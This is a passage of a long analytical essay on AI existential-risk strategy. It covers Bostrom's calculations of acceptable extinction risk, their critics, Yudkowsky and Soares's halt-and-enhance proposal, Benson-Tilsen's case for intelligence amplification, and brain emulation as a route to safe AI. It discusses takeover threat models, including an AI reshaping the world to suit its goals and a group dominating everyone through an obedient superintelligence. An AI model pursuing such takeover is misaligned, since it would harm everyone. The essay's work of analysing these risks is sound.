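The calculations so far have given a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as next year. People often care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people can expect anyway are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the simple calculation then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. In the worked case, the best waiting time rises from 9.4 to 11.3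 years.

Some readers complained that the figure of 1,400 was arbitrary, and one suggested that Bostrom could have picked a million or a billion. He agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary, but pointed out that the figure matters much less in the fuller models. At a 3 per cent discount rate, even a billion-year life is worth little more than 33 undiscounted years.

A better life after launch shortens the wait instead. With the same discounting, the wait drops to 6.7 years if each later year is twice as good as a year now. It rises again to 8.4 years if people also value each additional year somewhat less than the one before, with a remaining 21 per cent chance that everyone dies. Bostrom describes the effect of such caution as modest, which is fair for the change in dates, but most people would consider accepting a one-in-five chance of extinction far from cautious.

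### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers have a superintelligent system that is ready to launch, because they could then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He assumes that risk would fall at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, at 25 per cent for the following year, and much more slowly after that. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before using it widely.

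For a system that is ready now and carries a 50 per cent risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, exactly the length of the two fast periods, if the risk then falls by 5 per cent a year. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, the best pause is 4.1 years. The length of the pause therefore depends heavily on Bostrom's guess about how quickly safety research would slow down, for which he has no data.

Following the advice to hurry at the start can also bring the launch forward by years. One case in the model has the capability normally five years away, a starting risk of 50 per cent, and safety improving by 5 per cent a year until the capability arrives. The best plan is then to get the capability immediately and launch 1.3 years later, which is 3.7 years ahead of the normal schedule. The best launch date falls after the normal one only at higher starting risks, such as 80 per cent.

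Bostrom adds that the launch should depend on the results of safety tests. He also warns that a badly run pause could move the work to less careful countries or into military projects, or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause alone until its rivals catch up. But he says the leaders are at most a few months ahead of one another, so pausing safely for a year or more would require rivals to agree to stop together. Bostrom considers a limited agreement of that kind between the United States and China, with inspectors checking that the largest data centres are idle.

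### Whether the cure would come

All of these calculations assume that a safe superintelligence would end ageing soon after launch. Other people close to AI have also forecast rapid medical progress. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150, because life expectancy had nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But much of that earlier gain came from preventing child deaths, and it cannot be repeated. Amodei expected experiments and clinical trials to limit the pace, and he did not argue that the benefits would justify a large risk of extinction. Häggström notes in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei followed the essay with a long one on the dangers.

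Ray Kurzweil has advised people for decades to stay healthy until technology can keep them alive indefinitely. In 2024 he predicted that people who did so would reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which life expectancy rises by at least a year every year, in the early 2030s. Even for men in the leading regions of western Europe, the rise in life expectancy would have to become nearly five times as fast within a decade.

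Drugs that AI helped to design offer some early evidence. The best known is rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target protein and to design the molecule. In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported the first trial to test whether the drug might work. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for twelve weeks. Their main aim was to check safety, and side effects were somewhat more common at the two higher daily doses than on the placebo. They also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath, which rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20 in the 17 on the placebo.

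That is encouraging for patients who have few options. But the groups were tiny, the ranges of uncertainty around the two averages overlapped, and twelve weeks is too short to tell whether anyone lived longer. Other results have been mixed. In 2025 the company Recursion dropped a drug that AI had helped it find for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of human trials, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent of a small number succeeded, which is roughly normal. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but there is less sign that it is good at choosing which biological process to target.

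This is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because today's drug-design programs are nothing like one. But the trials do illustrate a limit that greater intelligence may not remove, which is the time it takes to observe a treatment's effects. Researchers needed twelve weeks to see a change in breathing. Finding out whether a treatment keeps sixty-year-olds alive to 150 could take ninety years, unless someone finds a reliable way to predict the result early. Bostrom himself says that near-superintelligent systems would be unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people. It is unclear why those obstacles would disappear once a full superintelligence is launched.

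The calculation can be extended to allow for doubt about the cure. If a safe superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of ending ageing, and people otherwise have the same 40 years left as before, life expectancy after a safe launch is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years. The acceptable risk of extinction is then 1 − 40/176, or 77 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of a cure gives an acceptable risk of 25 per cent. With a 3 per cent discount rate, however, a 10 per cent chance justifies a risk of only about 7 per cent. So someone who doubts the cure can still reach Bostrom's conclusion, but only by giving great weight to years of life many centuries away, or by expecting superintelligence to make life much better in other ways.

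The benefits might also reach only some people. One LessWrong commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got to live 1,400 years. Average human life expectancy would rise by a few hours. Others worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else for ever. The model leaves out such outcomes, and including them would lower the acceptable risk.

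### Future generations

Much of the criticism concerns the people the argument leaves out. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the discussion there that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The 25 per cent figure above supports his point. On this reasoning, a medieval ruler who gave an alchemist's dangerous elixir a 1 per cent chance of ending ageing should have accepted a 25 per cent risk of killing everyone.

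Habryka also compared the person-affecting view to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to survive. This is unfair, since the model counts everyone alive equally and, as another commenter pointed out, many people hold the view for altruistic reasons. But the view's indifference to extinction as such is still very hard to accept. It implies that if everyone became infertile tomorrow but lived happily to the end, humanity's disappearance would be no loss.

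Bostrom answered that he thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a sensible overall morality, and is worth studying separately for that reason, but that he was not defending it as correct or as his all-things-considered view. He also said that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on current services than on nuclear waste or the climate. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether any exist.

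Habryka has the stronger argument, because even a small concern for the future greatly changes how long people should be willing to wait. The commenter who found the error in the table also recalculated the waits for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, a person maximises their own life expectancy by waiting eight months, which leaves an expected 1,120 years of life. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, which cuts the chance of extinction at launch from 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

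The same commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows that the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple calculation gives the same favourable result for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as for a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, though it would at least leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it to show that such a risk was acceptable. He also said there may be reasons to treat a lottery of deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. There may well be, but they would be moral considerations that the model leaves out.

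### Consent and what people actually want

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom had argued in the paper that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since parents might want a delay for their children's sake, but adult children might want to hurry for their parents' sake. This argument works only for relatives who are already alive. A woman who hopes to have grandchildren has a reason to want a safer launch, and her wishes for her own parents don't cancel it.

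Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, suspects that most people would find the trade absurd. If asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of a thousand years, he thinks they would dismiss the question rather than answer 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. Neither he nor the commenters who share Bostrom's outlook have a survey to support their view. One of those commenters cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. That is some evidence about how people value future generations, but the study did not ask anyone to choose between extinction and a longer life.

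Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds a superintelligence, though he does not demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. The surgery comparison supports this objection. A heart patient may accept a dangerous operation because the life at stake is his own, but no surgeon may perform an operation that will also kill everybody outside the hospital if it fails, however good the patient's odds are.

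When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom said that one can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who ought to make it, and that the real decision will probably come from processes that are far from ideal. The first claim is true, and the paper states that it supports no particular policy. But its abstract says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", and Kulveit expected people to quote such lines to argue for speed and ignore the qualifications. Bostrom admitted that this was plausible.

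### Other ways to save people now alive

The case for haste is strongest if only superintelligence could save people alive today. If another treatment cut the yearly death rate from 2.5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, the best wait for superintelligence in the worked case would lengthen from 9.4 years to about 32. Bostrom gives a similar example: if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although he models progress in AI safety in great detail. Bostrom replied that longevity research had been slow so far. He thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

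Cryonics is the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it worked, it would also make waiting for AI less harmful. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve enough of the brain, but hardly anyone signs up.

Several readers would rather use the time to make people more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a version of this in which, after their proposed ban, genetically enhanced researchers would work out how to build a superintelligence safely.

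## The view that humans should be made smarter before superintelligence is built

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that nobody is close to knowing how to make one safe. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose that the world stop developing superintelligence and use the time to make some people smart enough to solve alignment.

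Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the halt has to come first. They expect that even a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades, too long to win a race against companies that might build a superintelligence in six years. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success only if it contributed to an effective international treaty shutting AI down, as The Decoder reports in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. He and Soares describe enhancement as the most promising of several things to try during a halt, but admit that it may not work. They invite people who dislike the idea to support the halt anyway.

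### Why not give the problem to an AI

Many researchers who find alignment too hard hope that AI systems will solve it for them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment when the best human researchers cannot would already be smart enough to be dangerous. Its makers also could not train it directly to solve alignment, or check any plan it produced, because nobody knows which answers are right.

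An enhanced human would have essentially the same brain and emotions as everyone else, including an ordinary concern for other people. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" for this reason. They want a modest increase in intelligence, to a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. People at that level would only have to work out how to design a superintelligence deliberately, whereas today's developers train their systems without understanding what goes on inside them. The enhanced people would not have to stay sane while their own minds grew millions of times larger.

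Yudkowsky and Soares most want the extra intelligence to help researchers tell whether they have really solved a problem. In principle, an alchemist's mistaken belief that he can turn lead into gold should feel different from a nuclear physicist's correct one. In practice, scientists often can't tell whether they are right until an experiment fails, and with superintelligence a failed experiment might kill everyone. People can sometimes get a hard answer right without much trial and error, as Einstein did when he worked out general relativity from very little evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would do so regularly.

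Enhanced humans have a smaller advantage over AI than it seems, because ordinary people could not check an enhanced researcher's solution either. They would have better reason to trust her motives, but sincere people are often wrong. A long record of being right in other fields would help, though even strong assurances can mislead. In the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), its author, Wei Dai, points out that some widely used encryption methods were found to be insecure years after proofs of their security were published. The proofs had relied on a false assumption, such as one about what an attacker could do. He would want thousands of researchers to examine any solution to alignment for years or decades, which would be possible during a long halt but not if a small team worked in secret.

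Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people might reasonably fear that the enhanced group would seize power. They suggest starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and putting them in an institution with good incentives. They think the risk would be manageable, but they do not explain how such an institution would work.

### Benson-Tilsen's case for smarter people

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen used to work on AI alignment and now tries to speed up the development of genetic methods for raising intelligence. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would lower the existential risk from AI. He has in mind gains of 30 to 50 IQ points. A gain of 30 points would take someone with an average IQ of 100 into roughly the top 2 per cent, and a gain of 50 would take them to a level that about one person in 2,300 reaches.

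He expects parents to use the technology for their future children, and does not imagine a chosen team. He assumes it will be open to everyone, because restricting it seems to him impractical and unfair. He also says his confidence comes partly from Yudkowsky's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the view separately.

His quickest argument applies Bostrom and Ord's reversal test to existential risk. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest one, so raising it would probably help. He adds that this is not really a proof.

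He may be wrong even about lower intelligence. If every computer scientist lost 30 IQ points, superintelligence might be centuries away, and someone who cared only about the risk from AI could welcome that. The test is also weaker for large changes, such as 30 to 50 points. Benson-Tilsen himself later gave another possible answer to it, which is that the laws and customs that restrain dangerous technology developed around people as they are, and could stop working if people suddenly changed.

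A better argument is that good outcomes are harder to bring about than bad ones. Helping a patient through surgery takes far more knowledge than cutting them open. Benson-Tilsen thinks an AI that benefits humanity likewise requires many more ideas than one that kills everybody. If a lack of ideas is the main obstacle, extra intelligence should help with the good outcome more than the bad one.

He thinks this is especially true of problems that allow only one attempt. A company can reach a dangerous AI system by trial and error, learning from many earlier ones that fail harmlessly. But the people who try to make the first superintelligence safe might not get a second try, so they have to work out in advance what could go wrong.

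Whether making people smarter improves safety depends on how much smarter they become. Suppose, on an invented scale, that building a superintelligence takes an ability of 8 and making it safe takes 10. Raising the ablest people from 7 to 9 would let them build a superintelligence but not make it safe. Raising them to 11 would let them do both, though others could still build an unsafe one first. Yudkowsky and Soares say that one or two steps beyond Einstein might be enough, but this is a guess, since nobody knows how hard alignment is.

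Benson-Tilsen also argues that abundance would weaken the motive to build AI. If millions of brilliant people were already curing cancer and ageing, fewer people would want to risk building a superintelligence to do it, and companies would find the risk harder to defend in public. He also thinks richer societies are kinder and have more resources to supervise dangerous research, and he cites the long trend towards better health, more freedom and less war. But the race to build superintelligence is taking place in some of the richest societies in history. In his 2026 *FAQ* on whether AI will arrive too soon for enhancement to help, Benson-Tilsen concedes that the effect on motives is "presumably not very large", since many developers want money, power or status.

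He also hopes that more intelligent developers would see the danger for themselves, much as someone who understands exponential growth intuitively is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. Some developers now dismiss their critics as ignorant about AI. They would find this harder if the critics had the agreement of nearly all the people who were clearly more able than these developers and knew more about AI.

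### How it could backfire

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason Benson-Tilsen could think of why smarter people might make AI more dangerous. He does not believe many of them as stated, but says some give him pause.

Enhanced people might join the AI industry. The work is well paid and prestigious, and it suits people who like technical puzzles. Clever young people have continued to choose it despite many public warnings that AI could cause human extinction, which is some evidence that enhanced people would too.

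New recruits might also help alignment research less than capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. Capabilities researchers can run experiments, see whether the system has improved, and combine their methods with other people's. Nobody can yet run experiments on a superintelligence. According to Benson-Tilsen, progress in alignment often consists of learning why a promising approach cannot work, so newcomers have to absorb most of what is known before they can contribute. The work also takes patience and a willingness to find flaws in one's own ideas, which may have little to do with IQ. He therefore thinks moderately clever recruits would help capabilities research, while alignment would benefit mainly from exceptional ones.

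Regulation depends even less on new ideas. People who want to restrict AI already know what they want to tell politicians and voters. Explaining it takes much work, and their listeners have other things to worry about and need time to absorb it. Most of those listeners are already alive and would get little or no enhancement.

Human enhancement could increase the risk from AI if it sped up research but not diplomacy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the present pace companies would need 20 years to build a superintelligence, alignment researchers would need 60 years to learn how to make it safe, and governments would need 15 years to agree on a ban. The ban would come first, but if enhanced people doubled the speed of both kinds of research and did nothing for diplomacy, superintelligence would arrive after 10 years, five years before the ban and 20 years before researchers knew how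 to make it safe. For alignment to come first without a ban, enhancement would have to speed it up more than three times as much as it sped up capabilities.

A ban already in force would change the result, so Yudkowsky and Soares want it to come first. But enhanced people could also weaken the ban. Benson-Tilsen expects extra intelligence to speed up theoretical work more than large training runs. Inspectors can detect a huge data centre by its demand for electricity and chips, but they would have far more trouble finding a few theorists with ordinary computers.

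Enhancement could also cause conflicts that distract governments from AI. A country that feared falling behind a rival with enhanced citizens might hurry its AI programme. In *New cause area* (2026), Benson-Tilsen asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum to support work on enhancement. One commenter objected to any discussion of the subject because of its links to eugenics. Another imagined that Bulgarians embraced enhancement and Romanians banned it, and predicted that Bulgarians would come to treat Romanians as inferiors. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary too much to be clearly separate from everyone else, though he had not investigated this worry. His answer is not very reassuring, because people have often despised their neighbours over much smaller differences.

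His more general reply to such objections is that a society that steers its cleverest people into dangerous work already has a serious problem, and that fixing it would also take intelligence. That may be true, but enhanced people would grow up in the society as it is, and some of them could be building AI before others had reformed it.

### Whether intelligence brings strategic good sense

Benson-Tilsen illustrates one of the worries on his list with a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. This would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. A technology that raised IQ without raising wisdom might be similarly disastrous for humanity.

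A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argued that more intelligent people might just create harder problems for humanity to mishandle. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and said almost none of them are trying to do anything about the existential risk from AI. Ten years ago, the explanation could have been that they had never thought about AI, but that is no longer plausible. The commenter concluded that intelligence seems to add surprisingly little to strategic competence, meaning the ability to see which problems matter most and act sensibly on them.

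Someone else in the discussion pointed out that the figure of 11 million assumes a world average IQ of 100, which comes from rich countries. An average of 90 gives about a million. The argument still holds with the lower figure. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* gives a rough figure of 3,000 people working on AI safety, and even if all of them had IQs above 145, they would be only 0.3 per cent of that million.

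But a low share does not mean that intelligence is unrelated to concern about AI. If only 1,000 of the 3,000 had IQs above 145, people that intelligent would still be more than two hundred times as likely as the average person to work on AI safety.

A more useful comparison is between clever people who try to make AI safe and those who make it more powerful. A commenter under Wei Dai's post judges that existing geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI. On the simplest assumption, a world with more geniuses would make faster progress on everything and reach the same disaster sooner. The commenter gives no figures, but Benson-Tilsen agrees that theoretical work on capabilities greatly exceeds alignment research.

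The same commenter considers and rejects the reply that enhancement might carry people past a dangerous middle range, in which they are clever enough to help build a superintelligence but not clever enough to see that they shouldn't. The commenter argues that intelligence and good sense about AI seem to vary somewhat independently among people today. This doesn't rule out a threshold above the intelligence of anyone alive, but it gives little reason to expect one. High intelligence did not stop von Neumann, whom Yudkowsky and Soares use as a benchmark, from favouring a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union in about 1950.

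The institute Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 began by trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would be more moral. By its later account, quoted under Wei Dai's post, it turned to alignment around 2003. Wei Dai thinks its plan of about 2013, to build a world-altering safe AI, was also a mistake, and wonders why more people did not argue against it. He credits Yudkowsky with changing his mind, which few people do, but thinks the delays did harm. The enhancement proposal relies on a milder form of the institute's original assumption, that more intelligence will improve the judgement of people who already mean well.

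Psychological research offers some support to both sides. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reported in 2013 that people's tendency to evaluate evidence in a way that favours their own opinions has very little to do with intelligence. But in forecasting tournaments run by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, more intelligent volunteers tended to predict world events more accurately. *Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes* argues that some skills crucial to AI research, such as writing efficient code, have little bearing on strategy.

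Benson-Tilsen gave the commenter a provisional answer. He thinks strategic competence, like solving deep philosophical problems, understanding other people, organising large groups, and wisdom, takes high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. People who have those traits can achieve much more if they are also more intelligent. People who lack them can partly compensate by being very clever and working very hard, but a lot of cleverness makes up for only a little of what is missing. He concludes that raising intelligence is still very valuable, and that people should also look for ways to encourage the other traits, for example through good parenting.

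This account is plausible, and it explains why he wants enhancement on a large scale. If enough parents use the technology, some of their children will happen to have the missing traits too. If one person in a thousand has them, ten thousand enhanced people would include ten good strategists, and a million would include a thousand. But the million would also include 999,000 equally clever people without the traits, many of whom could go to work for AI companies. A thousand excellent strategists could still achieve a great deal if the people in power listened to them. The commenter under Wei Dai's post doubts that they would, because the people who run governments and companies are seldom the most intelligent available.

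### The length of the halt

In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement is almost useless if dangerous AI arrives within 15 years, since the enhanced people would still be children. He thinks nobody should be confident that it will arrive so soon, and he uses a simple calculation to show that enhancement is worth pursuing even if it probably will. He assumes that the chance of such an AI arriving is the same every year, then calculates how much it would help if enhanced people were ready to save the world in 40 years instead of 50. His examples use yearly chances of 10 and 5 per cent. The 1 per cent row below is added here to illustrate what a fairly effective halt might achieve.

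| Yearly chance of arrival | Chance it has not arrived after 40 years | After 50 years | Gain from being ready ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 percentage point |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5 points |
| 1% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6 points |

A gain of 5 percentage points would be enormous for a single research programme. But in the same row, the AI arrives before the enhanced people are ready 87 per cent of the time. A halt that cut the yearly chance of its arrival from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the chance of lasting 40 years without it by 54 points, about ten times the gain from speeding up the biology by a decade. The 5-point gain also depends on the enhanced people succeeding. If they had only a one in five chance of removing the danger, the gain would shrink to 1 point.

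Benson-Tilsen agrees that a halt is a top priority, but asks what it would be for. He compares a halt with no long-term plan to bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull. This is a good reason to start work on enhancement before anyone agrees to a halt, provided that enhancement would help on balance.

Other proposals for slowing AI tend to allow much less time. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. After a decade of cautious work on alignment, superintelligence arrives in 2040, when a child conceived today would be about 13.

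### Who would be enhanced

Benson-Tilsen wants enhancement to be widely available because he expects most people to oppose building superintelligence. Wide access would make this majority better at restraining the minority who want to go ahead, whereas a small enhanced group might escape the majority's control. He also fears that an early group of enhanced people could share the same mistaken views about AI and have enough prestige to persuade everyone else.

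Most families might not use the technology even if it were cheap and legal. By his very rough figures, public opinion is split about 45 to 55 on using genetic methods to prevent disease and 30 to 70 on using them to raise intelligence. The first parents to use them would therefore probably be unusually enthusiastic about new technology, and he worries that they might pass on a reckless attitude to their children. A carefully chosen team like the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe would be easier to direct towards alignment, but it would give the advantage to only a few people.

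There are cheaper ways to raise intelligence across a whole population. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that a charity working to eliminate lead exposure can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen said that would be fantastic if true, but that humanity most needs more exceptionally intelligent people, and that the gains from removing lead can't be repeated once the lead is gone. Another member thought the world was held back more by a failure to carry out existing ideas, in which case raising average intelligence would matter more than adding a few geniuses.

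The biological part of the proposal has the best evidence, since studies of large populations have linked many genes to intelligence. Nobody has measured how much a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points would speed up alignment or capabilities research, and the belief that it would favour alignment rests on judgement. There is good evidence that AI companies attract clever people, which suggests that enhancement would favour capabilities unless AI development were halted. The proposal looks much better with a halt lasting decades, because enhanced people who wanted to work on AI openly would have to work on making it safe.

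Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably leave his current work to join a large enough project to enhance adults, but he knows of no method that is both likely to work and feasible soon. He thinks whole brain emulation would work eventually, but would take longer than genetic methods and be very dangerous.

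## The view that brain emulation is a safer path than AI

An enhanced researcher would still have one body and twenty-four hours in a day. If someone copied her brain into a computer accurately enough, the upload might think much faster than she does and work alongside thousands of copies of itself. Supporters hope to get far more alignment work from minds that people already have some reason to trust.

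In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon presented emulation as a stage on the way to advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as humans at most or all mental work.) She did not expect a world of uploads to last, because uploaded researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones. But she thought the AI that followed would probably turn out better if uploads came first.

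Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing three routes to AGI. Programmers could design it from scratch, borrow the brain's methods, or emulate a particular person. Eth expects safety to follow a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more like a brain. Safety falls at first, because brain-like systems are messy and harder to give the desired values. It rises steeply as the AI approaches an exact copy, because the copy already has human values. On this view, emulation is probably the safest route and brain-inspired AI the most dangerous.

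### What an upload would bring with it

A powerful AI would rearrange the world to suit its goals, and Salamon says that designing one that leaves room for people is like threading a needle. Its makers would have to find a reliable way to give it any goal at all, and then express ideas such as fairness and happiness in a form it could use. Eth thinks the makers of an upload could largely skip both tasks, since a copy of a compassionate person should already be compassionate.

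People also have long experience of how humans behave. Psychologists and psychiatrists could examine an upload for antisocial tendencies, which Eth thinks would be much easier than checking an unfamiliar kind of mind. Engineers would very likely emulate simple animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, before they emulated people. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, counts the warning this would give as an advantage.

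Eth also expects mistakes to matter less. The brain copes well with small disturbances, and a malicious upload would start with roughly human abilities. About seven billion people had such abilities when he wrote, and none had taken over the world. He thinks an upload would improve itself fairly slowly because the brain's tangled structure is hard to redesign. These arguments are reassuring about one upload running at normal speed, but less so about a million copies working together, because human history offers no example of that.

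Uploads that run faster than people could get more work done during a project's lead over its rivals. Salamon uses the example of the atomic bomb, for which she puts America's lead over the next country at four years. With the same lead, uploads running a thousand times faster than people would experience 4,000 years before rivals caught up, and could use that time to design safety measures. At five times human speed, they would have 20 years.

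A computer experiment that takes a month would feel like 83 years to an upload running at a thousand times human speed. Salamon sees an advantage in this speed difference, because the uploads could keep track of the AI programs they were testing, and faster computers would speed up the uploads as well as the programs. But it also means that the uploads could use most of the 4,000 years only for thinking. The benefit therefore depends on how much of the alignment problem researchers can solve without large experiments.

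Eth suggests another use for fast uploads. An AI can use people's feedback on its behaviour to learn what they want, but a person can give only so much feedback in a day. An upload running a thousand times faster could give a thousand times as much.

The case for emulation as a safer path depends on uploading the right people. Eth thinks early uploads would be more ethical than the average person, because the public would debate whom to upload, and more people would want to upload someone more ethical than themselves than someone less ethical. He admits that unethical people might pay for their own uploading, and that once uploads became a source of cheap labour, the market would favour profitable workers over kind ones.

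### How faithful the copy would have to be

Even a perfect copy of a human being would have human faults. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues point out in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) that people wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation. They doubt that choosing an admirable person such as Gandhi would solve the problem, and would rather copy selected features of the brain, such as its reliable perception and its capacity for cooperation. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions the further worry that an upload might behave less morally than the original because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. Someone who has been patient and honest all her life has never been able to make thousands of copies of herself, or thought so much faster than her colleagues that a short wait felt like weeks.

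An imperfect copy might have other faults that no human has. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a central, unresolved question about which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Antidepressants and sedatives can change how people feel and what they remember without altering much of the brain's wiring. An emulation with the right wiring and slightly wrong chemistry might therefore resemble the original person on an untested drug. The errors might also take weeks to appear, because the slow processes that strengthen or weaken connections between brain cells are harder to study than fast electrical signals.

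In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom predicted that a cruder kind of emulation would produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before the technology could preserve a person's beliefs, desires and personality. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also founded organisations that study existential risk, raised a similar possibility at a workshop described in Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019), that an upload might gain some advantage by giving up part of its humanity.

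Commercial pressure could make this more likely. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises his point that copying someone's values might take greater accuracy than copying their ability to work. A company could then have an upload good enough to sell before it had a trustworthy one, and customers who wanted an upload to do their accounts might not pay more for one whose values had been copied accurately.

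Uploads would also become less familiar as people changed them. Salamon suggests that uploads could in principle make themselves more intelligent, but warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Using faithful copies to study AI is safer in this respect than turning a copy into a superintelligence, which would require everyone to trust that a person's character could survive changes far larger than any drug has caused.

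### Brain-inspired AI might come first

Bostrom had two further objections, which would apply even if a faithful upload were safer than an AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that research aimed at emulation might produce brain-inspired AI instead, because scientists could learn enough about the brain to borrow some of its methods long before they could copy a whole person. Speeding up the research would then bring forward the kind of AI he considered most dangerous.

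He distrusted brain-inspired AI because its makers could get it to work without understanding it. In The Conversation, he compares them to a student who passes an exam by copying a classmate's answers. Brain-inspired AI would also lack the compassion that a copy of a whole brain might keep. By contrast, *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a 2017 proposal to favor brain-inspired designs, because people could use their extensive knowledge of human drives to anticipate dangers and plan the system's training.

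Bostrom's preferred alternative in 2014 was an AI built from first principles, whose makers might be able to prove theorems about what it would do. Developers have instead continued to train systems they poorly understand. If people are going to build AI this way anyway, brain-inspired AI looks less bad by comparison, although it could still be worse.

Salamon was also unsure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs fast computers, detailed brain images, and enough neuroscience to interpret them. Progress in all three would also help people build brain-like AI. Eth therefore supports emulation research only if it does not make brain-inspired AI more likely to arrive first.

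He thinks tiny probes that record activity inside living brains would meet this condition. In his view, emulation would need the fine detail they provide, while brain-inspired AI might need only general principles. The probes would also help brain-inspired AI catch up with ordinary AI, but Eth guessed that those two would arrive so far apart that a few years' help would be unlikely to change their order. He guessed that emulation and brain-inspired AI would probably arrive close together, so the probes could change which came first. This matters only if both come before ordinary AI. If ordinary AI comes first, the probes would affect only which of the other two comes second. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, emulations will probably arrive in the distant future or after AGI, if anyone ever creates them.

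### The second transition

Bostrom's other objection is that uploads would not remove the need to deal with superintelligence. The design of the human brain limits how capable an upload can become, and an AI would not have that limit. A world of uploads would eventually have to go through a second dangerous transition, to superintelligence. A world that built a safe superintelligence first would face only one dangerous transition, because the superintelligence could manage the arrival of uploads.

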